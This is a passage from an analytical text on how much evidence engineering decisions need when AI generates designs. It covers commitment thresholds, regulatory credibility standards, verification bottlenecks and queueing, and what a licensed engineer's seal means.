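| Level | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Minimum probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | $50 | $2 | 4% |
| Experimental | $2,000 | $200 | 9% |
| Implementation | $20,000 | $10,000 | 33% |
| Integration | $200,000 | $600,000 | 75% |
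| Irreversible | $1 million | $20 million | 95% |

An engineer who thinks a bracket has a one in ten chance of working should print and test it, but would need to be at least 95% sure it works before ordering the tooling.

Suppose the company is 90% sure when it reaches that last decision. It could commit at once, or first pay $0.1 million for a test that catches 95% of bad designs and passes every good one. Over 1,000 such decisions, the results in millions of dollars would be:

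| | Commit now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 900 good designs | 900 | 900 |
| Loss from bad designs | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Cost of testing | 0 | 100 |
| Total | −1,100 | +700 |
| Average per decision | −1.1 | +0.7 |

With the test, the company gains an average of $0.7 million instead of losing an average of $1.1 million. A design that passes is 99.4% likely to be good, well above the 95% threshold. If a design fails, the company loses only the price of the test.

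The company would still break even on average if the test caught only 60% of bad designs. If the test caught 95% of bad designs but wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, the average gain would fall to $0.61 million. But these catch rates have to hold for bad designs that have already passed the earlier checks. If the new test misses so many of the same flaws that it catches only half of those designs, the company loses $0.2 million on average and would do better to drop the design.

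By the same arithmetic, testing stops being worthwhile when a design is more than about 99.5% likely to be good, because the $0.1 million test then costs more than the losses it prevents. Once a design has passed one test, a second independent test of the same quality would therefore barely pay for itself.

Architecture 2.0 makes a similar comparison by dividing the expected change in confidence by the resources needed to get it. It suggests that an hour of expert review that catches a basic security flaw may be worth more than 100 hours of computing that slightly narrows a performance estimate. However, the change in confidence is an imperfect measure of a test's value. If a decision needs *p* to be at least 95%, a test that raises *p* from 94% to 96% can justify it, but a test that produces the much larger increase from 50% to 70% can't.

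### When waiting is better than committing

The threshold formula assumes that the company must commit now or never. Often the company can wait and learn more, in which case committing now may be premature even if the average result is positive.

Suppose the company is 96% sure of the bracket. Committing now gains 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 = $0.16 million on average. The company could instead run the bracket in a trial machine for six months, which would show for certain whether the bracket lasts. The delay would cost $0.1 million whatever the result. If the company goes ahead only when the bracket lasts, it gains 0.96 × 1 − 0.1 = $0.86 million on average. Waiting is better by $0.7 million, even though the company's confidence was already above the 95% threshold.

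With this option available, the company should commit at once only if the expected loss from a bad bracket is smaller than the cost of the delay. This requires (1 − *p*) × 20 to be less than 0.1, so *p* must exceed 99.5%.

The advantage of waiting comes from the $20 million loss, which the company can't reverse. If it could withdraw a bad bracket for $0.5 million in total, committing now would gain $0.94 million on average, and waiting would be a mistake.

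Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop wild land whose future value is uncertain. Preserved land can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. They concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible choice should be reduced to account for the options it removes. This adjustment applies even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks, because it reflects the value of being able to act on better information later.

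Delaying a commitment is useful only if there is a real chance of learning something in the meantime. If nobody installs the trial machine, the company loses six months and learns nothing. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if the old bracket is already cracking in customers' machines.

A smaller commitment can sometimes provide the needed evidence with less delay. If losses are proportional to the number of brackets sold, a first batch of 500 would put $0.2 million at risk instead of $20 million, and the evidence would come from how they perform in customers' machines. This wouldn't be acceptable if a single failure could kill someone.

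### How medicine, spaceflight and aviation grade evidence

Engineers in regulated fields have matched evidence to consequences for decades. The main standard for computer models of medical devices is V&V 40 from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The current edition, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), bases the credibility a model needs on how heavily a decision relies on the model and what happens if the decision is wrong. CMAC's *Stage 3* combines the same two factors into a risk class, which determines how much checking the model needs.

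ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee. A computational model identifies which size of tray is the worst case for a fatigue test. A maker that tests only that size still relies on the model despite the physical test. If the model picks the wrong size, a stronger tray could pass the test while a weaker one goes to patients.

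NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) applies the same idea with a grid of influence and consequence. Influence runs from 1, where ample test data from the real system make the model almost unnecessary, to 5, where the model is the only information available. Consequence runs from I (negligible) to V, which includes death, permanent disability or the complete loss of equipment.

| Model's influence | I: negligible | II: minor | III: moderate | IV: significant | V: catastrophic |
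|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model in a red cell is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. For a model in a yellow cell, project managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to require full compliance. For a model in a green cell, there is no strong reason to require full compliance.

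Suppose an AI system proposes an unusual lattice bracket that could cause a minor injury if it broke. Nobody has tested it or anything like it, so the stress solver's influence is 5, the consequence is III, and the cell is red. If the company then tests the real bracket in its real environment, the influence can fall to 2 and the cell turns green. The bracket still needs evidence, but most of it now comes from the test. Unfamiliar AI-generated shapes will tend to move models towards the top of the grid, because there are fewer similar parts to compare the shapes with. In the last column, the model stays in a yellow cell even with ample test data.

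NASA also grades a model's development on five factors, each from 0 to 4. For validation, level 2 means the main results agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 4 requires every output to agree with data from the real system across its full range of operation. The standard warns against combining the factors into one score. A model with four 4s and a 0 for validation would average 3.2, although nobody had shown that its results match the real system's behavior.

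In aviation, the level depends mainly on the worst effect a failure could have. DO-178C, the airborne software standard published in 2011 and still current, has five levels. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives. The number falls to 26 at level D, for minor failures, and to zero at level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Engineers assign levels to aircraft functions using a companion guideline, currently SAE International's ARP4754B (2023), which sometimes allows a part to have a lower level if an independent part would contain its failure.

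Unlike Architecture 2.0, these schemes have no separate scale for how hard a decision is to undo. Their consequence categories capture part of this, since a death or the destruction of a spacecraft is irreversible. But the ASME and NASA schemes have the advantage of accounting for how much a decision relies on one particular model, which Architecture 2.0's five levels don't do. A company could use both approaches by letting the commitment level determine how much proof it needs, then checking most carefully whichever model or test provides most of that proof.

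Szabó, whose company develops engineering software, objects that the ASME and NASA standards emphasise credibility instead of reliability. A team can show that it did all the appropriate checks without showing that its predictions are accurate enough for the decision. The objection is fair if a company treats compliance as permission to proceed. It is weaker against NASA's standard used as intended, because that standard also requires analysts to tell decision-makers how uncertain the results are, or to state plainly that they have no estimate.

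Some AI models fit these schemes better than others. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* reports that the guidance draws on V&V 40 but excludes standalone machine-learning models.

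In the handbook to its standard, NASA (2026) says that a machine-learning model that imitates a slower simulation needs the same credibility and risk evaluation as any other model if engineers rely on it for a critical decision. The machine-learning model inherits the simulation's assumptions and adds limitations of its own. NASA says engineers should test it on data that wasn't used in training, and check that the training data cover abnormal conditions and aren't "too clean". The handbook warns that these checks may be difficult or impossible when the developer keeps the training data private.

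According to the handbook, the standard is less applicable to AI that doesn't predict how a real system will behave. The standard would therefore cover an AI model that estimates the bracket's stress, but might not cover one that only draws the bracket. The drawing would still need every check its commitment level requires.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose an AI agent makes 40 small changes to the machine around the bracket in one month. Each is easy to undo on the day it is made, so each counts as low commitment and is accepted with little evidence. But later changes build on earlier ones, and by the end of the month, undoing the third change may mean redoing the 37 that followed. If each change has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one serious mistake in the 40 is about 33%.

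This is a weakness in any scheme that grades steps one at a time. Architecture 2.0's trigger for effects on other teams would catch some cases, but not a long series of changes within one team. A better measure is the cost of returning to the last version that someone reviewed properly. The company can require a new review whenever that cost passes a set limit, even if no single change seems important.

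### Money already spent and dates already promised

Suppose the company has spent $3 million developing the bracket by the time it reaches the tooling decision, and is still 90% sure of the design. The $3 million is gone either way, so committing without a test still loses $1.1 million on average. But a manager may feel that stopping would "waste" the $3 million and count it as a cost of not committing. The confidence needed to commit then appears to fall from 95% to 81%, so the manager goes ahead at 90%.

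Past spending can legitimately lower the threshold when it reduces what remains to be paid. If $0.5 million of the tooling is already paid for and has no other use, the company now stands to gain $1.5 million or lose $19.5 million. The correct threshold is then 93%, which the bracket still doesn't meet.

A promised delivery date creates similar pressure, and critics of Architecture 2.0's design records predict that teams will abandon the records when a deadline approaches. Architecture 2.0 responds that a record takes a few minutes to fill in and that skipping it creates more work later. This addresses the complaint about paperwork, but a team can complete the record on time and still lower the threshold of proof to fit the schedule.

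Writing down the threshold before the results arrive makes any later change to it visible. NASA requires reports to decision-makers to include explicit warnings about unmet acceptance criteria and waived requirements, and recommends including dissenting technical opinions. A company could also bar anyone responsible for the delivery date from lowering a threshold alone.

### What the numbers can hide

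The 95% threshold for the tooling is less precise than it looks, because it depends on a guess about how much a bad bracket would cost. The threshold would be 83% if the cost were $5 million and 98% if it were $50 million. Reasonable people could defend any of these figures, and someone who wants the project to continue can choose the lowest threshold.

The probability is usually even less certain. By the previous section's formula, it takes 59 tests in a row without a failure to support a 95% threshold with 95% confidence, and 598 to support the 99.5% figure from the waiting example. For a single new bracket, "90% sure" is an engineer's opinion. The engineer can still use the formula in reverse. Ordering the tooling means betting at odds of 20 to 1 that the bracket is good, so an engineer who wouldn't accept that bet shouldn't sign the order.

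An average also does not show who gains and who loses. In the bracket example, the company receives the $1 million, but part of the $20 million may represent a mechanic's injury. Putting a price on the injury lets a large enough profit outweigh it. A separate limit on the remaining risk, as in the commitment rule, can prevent this if the company sets the limit before it knows how profitable the design will be.

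Averages are also a poor guide for a company that can't survive a single bad outcome. Knight Capital nearly collapsed after its 45 minutes of trading, and a good average over a thousand such decisions doesn't help a firm that goes bankrupt on the first. Such a company needs a limit on how much it will risk losing, however unlikely the loss seems.

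## Cheap generation and costly checking

Most of the safeguards in the previous sections, such as a vibration test, a second team's analysis, or a six-month trial, take time or money. AI systems now produce candidate designs far faster than a company can run these checks on them. Many engineers and economists conclude that checking now limits how much engineering gets done.

The argument starts from the fact that AI has made candidate designs easy to produce. A candidate is worth little until someone has checked it, and checking has not become easier at the same rate. Companies can't quickly add experts or test rigs, so extra candidates lengthen the queue for checking. Brian Neff, an engineer at the equipment maker Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that if AI makes design ten times faster and verification stays the same, "you've just shifted the bottleneck, or made it worse".

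Candidates are cheap, but usable designs cost more than the price per candidate. In the bracket ledger, 16 of 412 candidates passed the solver's limits. If each candidate cost $2 to generate, each passing design cost about $52. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of evidence from software, proposes counting a change as output only after it has passed review, testing, security and deployment checks. By that standard, the 396 brackets that didn't pass are a cost.

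Checking is also necessary, but few candidates need an expensive check. A company whose generator draws 10,000 brackets instead of 400 may still print only one, because cheap checks first remove most of the rest. The amount of expensive checking grows with the number of designs people want to use. It becomes unmanageable when many people, each with their own AI system, send designs to the same few reviewers.

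### The checking budget

Architecture 2.0 writes the total cost of checking as

*B* = Σ *nᵢcᵢ*,

where *nᵢ* is the number of checks of kind *i* and *cᵢ* is the cost of one. With invented costs, the bracket project's budget might look like this:

| Kind of check | Number | Cost of each | Total cost | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the stress solver | 412 | $2 | $824 | None |
| Find out why a run crashed | 31 | $50 | $1,550 | 15.5 hours |
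| Expert review of a passing design | 16 | $200 | $3,200 | 32 hours |
| Bench test | 1 | $500 | $500 | 4 hours |
| Total | | | $6,074 | 51.5 hours |

Suppose the generator produces ten times as many candidates, the same share passes, and the company still tests only one bracket. The cost rises to about $56,000, which the company may be able to afford. But the work takes 479 hours, or 12 weeks of an engineer's time, and the company may have only one engineer who can do it.

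Expert attention therefore needs its own line in the budget, in hours as well as dollars. Architecture 2.0 counts debugging, security review and integration as expert attention. Without that line, an automated design process can look cheap because the budget omits the work left to people. If a better automatic check removed 140 of the 160 designs awaiting expert review, the reviews would take 40 hours instead of 320. The book concludes that a design process speeds up only as cheap, independent checks settle more of the decisions before expensive checks are needed.

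The book measures the worth of one check as

*Vᵢ* ≈ ΔConf(*d* | *eᵢ*) / *cᵢ*,

the change in confidence about decision *d* that evidence *eᵢ* produces, divided by its cost. The ranking it gives also depends on the unit of cost. Suppose an expert review raises confidence by 10 percentage points for $200 and two hours of the expert's time. A batch of extra simulations raises it by 4 points for $400 and takes the expert 15 minutes to read. The review gives five times as much confidence per dollar, but the simulations give about three times as much per expert hour. A company that is short of experts should run the simulations first.

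### How much time instant generation could save

If checking takes a share *v* of a project's time and AI makes everything else *g* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*v* + (1 − *v*)/*g*).

Computer architects call this relationship Amdahl's law. For a 50-week project that spends 60% of its time on checking, it gives these results:

| Change | New length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
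| Generation becomes ten times faster | 32 weeks | 1.56 times |
| Generation becomes instant | 30 weeks | 1.67 times |
| Checking becomes twice as fast, generation stays the same | 35 weeks | 1.43 times |
| Generation becomes instant and checking twice as fast | 15 weeks | 3.33 times |

Once generation is ten times faster, further improvement saves at most two weeks. The possible gain is even smaller where generation was a small part of the work to begin with. In software, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code together take 25–35% of the total effort. Making both instant would make the whole process 1.33 to 1.54 times as fast.

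The calculation assumes that the amount of checking stays the same and that the designers don't help with it. Neff expects disciplined teams to move the time they save into verification. If the designers took over half of the 30 weeks of checking and worked alongside the existing checkers, the project would take 15 weeks, although they would have to avoid checking their own designs. If the extra candidates increased the checking from 30 weeks to 50, the project would take as long as before.

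### A queue near capacity

Delays can grow sharply even before reviewers run out of capacity. In the simplest queueing model, called M/M/1, jobs arrive at random and a single reviewer (or a team acting as one) handles them in turn. The time each job takes also varies at random. If the reviewer can complete μ jobs a week on average and λ arrive, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

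1 / (μ − λ) weeks.

For a reviewer who can complete ten a week:

| Designs arriving per week | Average time until the review is finished |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

Increasing the reviewer's load from 9 designs a week to 9.9 adds 10% to the work but makes the average delay ten times as long. A busy week creates a backlog, and a reviewer with almost no spare time takes months to clear it. At 12 designs a week, the backlog grows by about two every week.

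Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study work that AI drafts and people review. The average wait before a review starts is

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + *c*²) / 2] × *s*,

where ρ is the share of capacity in use, *s* is the average time a job takes, and *c*² measures how much that time varies. In the M/M/1 case, *c*² is 1. At nine arrivals a week, the wait is 9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.9 weeks, and the review itself adds the other 0.1.

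Because of the middle term, AI can reduce the average time per job and still lengthen the average wait. Suppose a stress analysis takes an engineer four hours on average by hand, with the same variation as in M/M/1. With an AI draft, checking takes only two hours, but one analysis in 20 contains an error that the check misses and that later takes 30 hours to repair. The average time per analysis falls from 4 hours to 3.5. If five analyses arrive in each 40-hour week, the average wait rises from 4 working hours to about 6, because each long repair delays everything behind it. If nine arrive, the wait falls from 36 hours to about 29, because at that load the half hour saved on the average job matters more than the occasional long repair.

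With 11 analyses a week, doing everything by hand would take 44 hours, more than the engineer has. Using AI for all of them would take 38.5 hours. The engineer can keep up only if at least 73% of the analyses go through AI. If checking and repair together averaged more than four hours per analysis, using AI for more of the work would make the overload worse, however quickly the AI wrote the drafts.

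Bartolucci and Vivo also predict that overloaded reviewers will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, because every extra hour on one draft delays all the others. In their model, this is a rational response to the queue and doesn't require tired or careless reviewers.

### What happened to software review

The most detailed measurements of review load come from software development. Programmers usually submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code.

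*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

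| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

This is roughly what the queueing model predicts. It also complicates the bottleneck argument, because review did not stop the company from doubling its output. The company kept up with reviewing by giving the average change less human scrutiny. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the code didn't suddenly get worse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. They also regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

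Lighter review would be a riskier way to clear a backlog of bridge joints or chip layouts, where mistakes are much harder to undo.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Adopting successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects developers worked on by 50%, and released versions by only 30%. Checking probably explains part of the gap, but demand may too. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use did not, and more reviewers would not increase demand.

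In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. AI reviewers have not reliably reduced their workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation at one large company between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, partly because people submitted about 8% more.

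*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports some contrary evidence from public GitHub projects, where developers merged AI agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every month studied. But they were also more likely to merge the agents' work without any review, so the shorter times don't show that checking had become faster.

### Chip verification was already half the work

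For hardware, the best regular source is a survey of chip verification by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which covers 604 people, found that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule.

Verification seems to have taken about half of project time long before AI could write circuit code. Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* gives averages of 49% for 2007 and 56% for both 2010 and 2012. In the same post, Harry Foster of Siemens says that the industry's favourite figure, 70% of effort, has no credible source. The survey began recruiting people differently in 2024, so Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against exact comparisons with earlier years. If verification takes about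 half of the time, instant generation would at most double the speed of an average project.

Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that *first-silicon success* fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026. The term means that the first version of a chip to come back from the factory is good enough for production. Both surveys used the new recruitment method, so the two figures are reasonably comparable, but only 320 people answered for such chips in 2026, and 5% of them would be 16 people.

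The fall is what one would expect if checking were failing to keep up with design. It doesn't show that AI-generated circuits are responsible, because the survey doesn't separate them from human-designed ones, and Foster warns against any single explanation. Chips now contain more processors, run more software and must meet more safety and security requirements. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though every block is correct, because the blocks interact in ways nobody tested. Checking can therefore become harder even if the number of designs stays the same.

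### Checks that AI makes cheaper

The weakest part of the bottleneck argument is the assumption that checking will stay slow. According to SemiWiki, debugging (finding out why a test failed) took 47% of verification time in an earlier edition of the chip survey. If verification took half of a project's time and AI made debugging instant, the project would finish about 1.3 times as fast.

Debugging is one of the main uses of AI in chip verification, along with writing tests and measuring how much of a design the tests cover. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of those surveyed use AI beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8% partly reflects tools that predate language models. The main obstacles to using AI were connecting it to existing tools, poor data and lack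 of trust, rather than cost.

Siemens has also tested AI agents that check whether fast electrical signals on a circuit board arrive intact. ETN, a Finnish electronics publication, reports that Siemens estimated a design with 112 high-speed channels would take three to four weeks to check in the usual way. The agents finished in a few hours, about 80 times faster by Siemens' calculation. They choose the signals, prepare the simulations and interpret the results, but established physics-based software still does the calculations. Siemens' own experts ran the test, and the company has no comparable figures from customers yet. Product manager David Wiens cautions that the result won't apply to every design.

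Wiens also says that an expert may currently have time to check only about 10% of a design, choosing the riskiest parts. If the 80-fold gain held up, the expert could check the whole design in an eighth of the time now spent on that 10%. A company could use the gain to find more faults as well as to finish sooner.

Mathematical proofs have also become easier to produce. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude model had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken 20 person-years. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 proof established that the code behaves as its specification says, whereas one of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Still, proofs of the newer kind were once too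 expensive for most of those libraries.

These examples suggest how far AI can reduce the cost of each kind of check:

| Check | What AI can speed up | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Preparing models, starting runs, reading results | The solver's own running time; comparing its errors with real measurements |
| Proof | Finding the steps | Deciding which statement is worth proving |
| Software and circuit tests | Writing tests, tracing failures | Knowing what the right answer is |
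| Physical test | Planning it, analysing the data | Ten million cycles at 50 a second still take 56 hours |
| Years of service | Spotting patterns in fault reports | Waiting for wear, corrosion and rare events |
| Choosing requirements | Suggesting what people may have left out | Deciding which risks and costs are acceptable |

A check that is easy to run isn't necessarily a good one. Bhati cites a Meta system that wrote software tests and filtered them automatically. In one evaluation, 75% of the tests built correctly and 57% passed reliably, but only 25% covered any code that the existing tests had missed. AI judges can also share the generator's errors, as described earlier, so adding more of them may do little to improve verification.

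Physical testing is different because spending more buys more tests but doesn't make any one test faster. Ten vibration rigs can test ten brackets at once, but each bracket still needs its 56 hours. As simulation and proof become faster, physical tests will take up a larger share of the remaining time, so the bottleneck is likely to shift to them.

### Checking in economic models

The most ambitious economic version of the argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result:

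cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here, *w* is the expert's pay, *t* is how long a mistake takes to become visible, and *S* is the expert's experience. A circuit that won't compile fails within seconds, so checking whether it compiles is cheap. A bracket that cracks after ten years is expensive to verify because someone remains responsible for it all that time. More experience lowers the cost of checking, unless the expert's pay rises just as fast.

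In this model, AI work is useful only if automating the task costs less than paying a person to do it, and if verifying the result costs less than people are willing to spend. Many tasks may meet the first condition but not the second. Catalini and colleagues place these tasks in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a company has a financial incentive to use unchecked work and leave others with part of the risk.

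They conclude that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value AI can create, but their production formula implies a cap only if the share of AI work that people can verify shrinks as the total grows. The formula multiplies human judgement by measurable work, each raised to a power. If both powers are one half, ten times as much verified AI work multiplies effective labour by √10, or about 3.2, with no increase in human judgement, and more verified work would keep raising it without limit.

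Demirer and colleagues estimate a stronger bottleneck from their software data. They put the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two (an assumption made here for illustration), doubling the AI output alone raises the final output by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. These gains depend heavily on the elasticity. The data cover tools used between 2022 and 2026, and Demirer and colleagues caution that the estimate may not apply to other fields.

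The theory also has a problem of definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that becomes measurable as "execution". The wing-spar study's automatic gate of 23 geometry checks would therefore not count as the scarce kind of verification. Proofs and simulations that become easier to run can't count against the theory either, because they leave the category as soon as a machine can do them. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) offers a more testable version. If checking is hard only because nobody has built the tools for it, that difficulty should have less effect on how companies organise their work as the tools improve.

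*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a single worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. Each further improvement in catching errors takes more effort than the last, so the worker may sensibly stop before finding them all. The worker may therefore check too little for the employer, who bears more of the loss from a mistake.

The newsletter causalinf treats "verification is the new bottleneck" as rhetoric and analyzes the problem in academic research as ordinary supply and demand. When research becomes cheaper to produce, people produce more of it. The same reasoning applies to engineering if the price includes checking. If a bracket costs $500 to design and $1,000 to check, free design cuts the total by a third. The company will probably order more brackets and spend more on checking, which needn't mean that anything has gone wrong.

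The wider dispute is about how long such limits last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts AI researchers who expect large effects on growth within years or decades with economists whose papers suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Coey attributes much of the difference to the economists' belief in "weak links", slow steps that hold back everything else. A weak link limits growth only while it stays slow, and the falling costs of simulation and proof show that some slow steps in engineering are speeding up.

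The supply of experienced checkers could shrink. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over the routine work that used to turn beginners into experts, leaving fewer people able to check difficult designs later. This is a prediction, and AI could also make training faster. Wiens expects agents to let engineers run checks in a simulation tool without years of experience in it. That would ease the shortage in the short run, but engineers who have never set up a simulation by hand may find it harder to notice when an agent has set one up wrongly.

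## What a human reviewer's acceptance adds

Suppose the AI-designed bracket has met the solver's limits and held its rated load on a bench, and the lead mechanical engineer now signs the tooling order. The signature may supply three things. It lets the factory go ahead, because the company has given this engineer the *authority* to decide. It identifies who has *responsibility* for the bracket if it breaks. It may also be *evidence* that the design is right, but only if the engineer looked for faults and would probably have found any.

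### Why authority and responsibility are not evidence

The company gave the engineer authority to accept designs before anyone had drawn the bracket, and the engineer would have the same authority over a bad one. Responsibility determines who faces the consequences later, whether the design is good or bad. A signature is evidence of a good design only to the extent that the reviewer is more likely to sign a good design than a bad one.

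In this invented example, three reviewers each receive 1,000 designs, of which 800 are good:

| Reviewer | Good designs signed | Bad designs signed | Share of signed designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Hurried | 760 | 180 | 81% |
| Careful | 760 | 60 | 93% |

All three reviewers have the same job title and would face the same penalty for a mistake. The hurried reviewer's signature should raise a reader's confidence by one percentage point.

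Responsibility could still improve the review indirectly, because someone who might lose a licence has a reason to look harder. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) provides some evidence that incentives matter. In its experiment with 180 people, changing the incentives significantly reduced how often participants relied on AI advice when they shouldn't have. But incentives don't give a reviewer the time or knowledge to find a fault. The lead engineer of the Florida footbridge was responsible for the design and still misjudged the cracks.

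### Accepting a draft and taking advice

Tan's framework includes two arrangements for work that needs human judgement. In the first, AI drafts the work and an authorised person accepts it, perhaps after changing it. In the second, AI gives advice and the person makes the decision. The advice stays on file, labelled as advice, and never becomes the deliverable. For the bracket, an engineer might approve a shape that AI has drawn, or read an AI system's list of possible failures and then write the load case. The wing-spar study used the first arrangement for four units of work and the second for six.

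Both arrangements require a record of who decided and with what authority, what that person did, what AI contributed, and the reasons and evidence behind the decision. Tan would keep AI out of a piece of work until the company has a process that produces this record.

The resulting guarantee is only that nothing is released without a recorded act by an authorised person, and that anyone can later see which parts came from AI. Tan doesn't promise that the decision is correct, or that the person decides better with AI than without it. The formula for comparing an AI process with the one it replaces doesn't apply to these arrangements. It holds only if the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the old process would have, but a person who has just rejected an AI draft may be influenced by having seen it.

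Under the advice arrangement, the record may look the same whether the engineer weighed the advice or retyped it, so the arrangement may be less safe than it sounds. Tan also warns about directing reviewers only to what the automatic checks leave out. If the software measures the clearance around the rear bolt and the engineer reviews the stress assumptions, perhaps nobody will check whether a mechanic can reach the bolt.

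### What an engineer must do before sealing a design

In the United States, a licensed engineer approves plans by signing and sealing them, and must have been in *responsible charge* of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, cites a model law that defines the term as direct control and personal supervision. The society says that reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in their development doesn't qualify. An Oregon administrative rule, also titled *Responsible Charge*, lists acts that show an engineer was in responsible charge, including choosing the method of work, setting quality controls, reviewing calculations and correcting errors.

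An engineer could therefore satisfy Tan's first arrangement and still have no right to seal the design. If AI drew the bracket and the engineer saw it only at the end, Tan's record would be complete, but the engineer would not have been in responsible charge.

NSPE's ethics board considered a case of this kind in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against professional journals but gave the plans only a cursory review, then sealed both. The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, but the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The engineer had the same authority and responsibility for both documents but had properly checked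 only the report.

The board found that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge, but that using AI to draft them was not unethical in itself. It also criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The board found no general duty to tell clients about AI use, though it advises engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

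The society is a membership body, and its opinions are not law. State boards and Canadian regulators can discipline engineers, and several have issued their own guidance. They include *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) from Alberta, and PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from Newfoundland and Labrador. If the bracket's drawing needed a seal, an engineer who followed all of this guidance would do the following first:

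| Duty | For the bracket | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within one's own competence | Know enough about printed metal to judge the AI's results | APEGA |
| Set the constraints and challenge the output | Choose the loads and limits before the generator runs, then ask why the arm is so thin | NSPE |
| Verify the input data | Confirm the 1,200-newton load and the alloy's strength | North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors |
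| Test the tool on problems with known answers | Try it on brackets whose measured strength is on file | PEGNL |
| Verify the output independently | Repeat the stress and buckling calculations by another method | PEGNL |
| Be able to reproduce the output without AI | Redraw the bracket and derive its strength | North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors |
| Keep auditable records | Save the tool's version, its role and every check | PEGNL |

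British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, similarly tells engineers to consider whether they can still meet the province's existing requirements for documented checking, direct supervision and independent review when they use AI (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Work*, 2025).

Some of these duties are hard to interpret. An engineer can redraw the final bracket and calculate its strength, but nobody could repeat a search through 412 shapes by hand. If North Carolina's "output" means the whole search, its rule would exclude many AI-generated designs. PEGNL lets engineers verify an output by traditional methods "or professional judgment", which a lax engineer could take to mean looking at the bracket and finding it plausible.

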